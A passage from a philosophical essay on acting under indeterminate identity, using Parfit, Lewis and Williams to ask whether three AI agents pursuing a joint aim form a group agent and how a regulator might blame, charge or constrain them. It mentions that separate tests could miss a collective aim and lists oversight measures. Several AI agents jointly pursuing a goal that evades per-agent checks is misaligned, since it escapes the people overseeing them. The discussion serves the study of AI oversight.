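In *Nonclassical minds*, Williams considers Derek Parfit's view that psychological connections matter in survival and identity doesn't. If Alpha and Omega are connected to degree 0.7, Alpha should care about Omega to that degree. Investing is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40, and refusing is worth −20, so Alpha should invest. David Lewis tried to show that identity can matter too, because it can hold to the same degrees as the connections. Williams argues that Lewis also needs a claim about desire, namely that people should care about a possible future self in proportion to how determinate the identity is.

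*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* reaches a different result for people who keep classical logic. If Alpha refused to invest however large Omega's reward was, Alpha would be treating Omega as definitely somebody else. If Alpha always invested, Alpha would be treating Omega as definitely Alpha. Alpha could invest whenever the reward exceeded a certain amount, but Williams thinks this makes sense only if truth comes in degrees or Alpha is ignorant of whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha is then left to choose at random. So Smith's theory suits a regulator that divides the responsibility, and Barnes and Williams's theory suits one that makes an arbitrary choice. A regulator that never charged borderline groups would be treating them as if they definitely didn't exist.

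The precedent is imperfect because Omega definitely exists, so the broker's money is sure to benefit somebody, whereas a charge against the group may be a charge against nobody. Another of Williams's examples is closer. A patient is borderline between life and death, and a doctor can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a cheap and mediocre one, or none. If van Inwagen is right that a dead body isn't a thing at all, then it is unsettled whether the patient exists. Williams's rules forbid the cheap treatment, because the excellent one is best if the patient is alive and no treatment is best if the patient is dead. This is hard to accept, because the cheap treatment seems a sensible response to a patient who is neither clearly alive nor clearly dead. The same doubt applies to the rule against dividing the responsibility.

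In the earlier paper on vague identity, Williams asks whether it is just to imprison an old man for crimes committed in "his" youth if it is unclear whether he is the same person. Williams finds it hard to see how anything ethically deep could depend on how we use a word. Likewise, if only our use of the word "agent" determines whether A, B and C make up a group agent, the justice of charging the group shouldn't depend on the answer, and the two columns of the regulator's table should contain the same figures. The regulator could then choose its measure without deciding whether there is a group.

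### What depends on the group

A, B and C make the same purchases in all ten worlds, so predictions about stocks and prices don't depend on whether a group agent exists. Treating the three as a single agent that aims at G may be the easiest way to predict what they will do, and it works equally well in every candidate world. If a group agent could make its members act as they otherwise wouldn't, predictions would depend on whether it existed. But people could then look for the difference in behaviour, and the question of its existence would probably be settled.

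Many safeguards also require only that the three members exist, so their designers needn't decide whether there is a fourth agent. A regulator could limit the share of the supply that the three agents hold between them, require a person to approve large purchases, or cut off the agents' access to the shared memory. Designers should test the three agents together, because no single agent aims at G and separate tests could miss it.

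Other rules do depend on the group. If a firm has a licence for at most three agents, it is unsettled whether the firm has broken its terms. If there is no group, a contract with it binds nobody, and a penalty meant to stay with it when other agents replace A, B and C applies to nobody. The regulator could avoid these problems by counting only individual programs and applying the penalty to whichever agents take over the three roles. But rewording the rules in this way would not settle whether a group deserves blame for G, or whether shutting the team down would harm anyone besides A, B and C.
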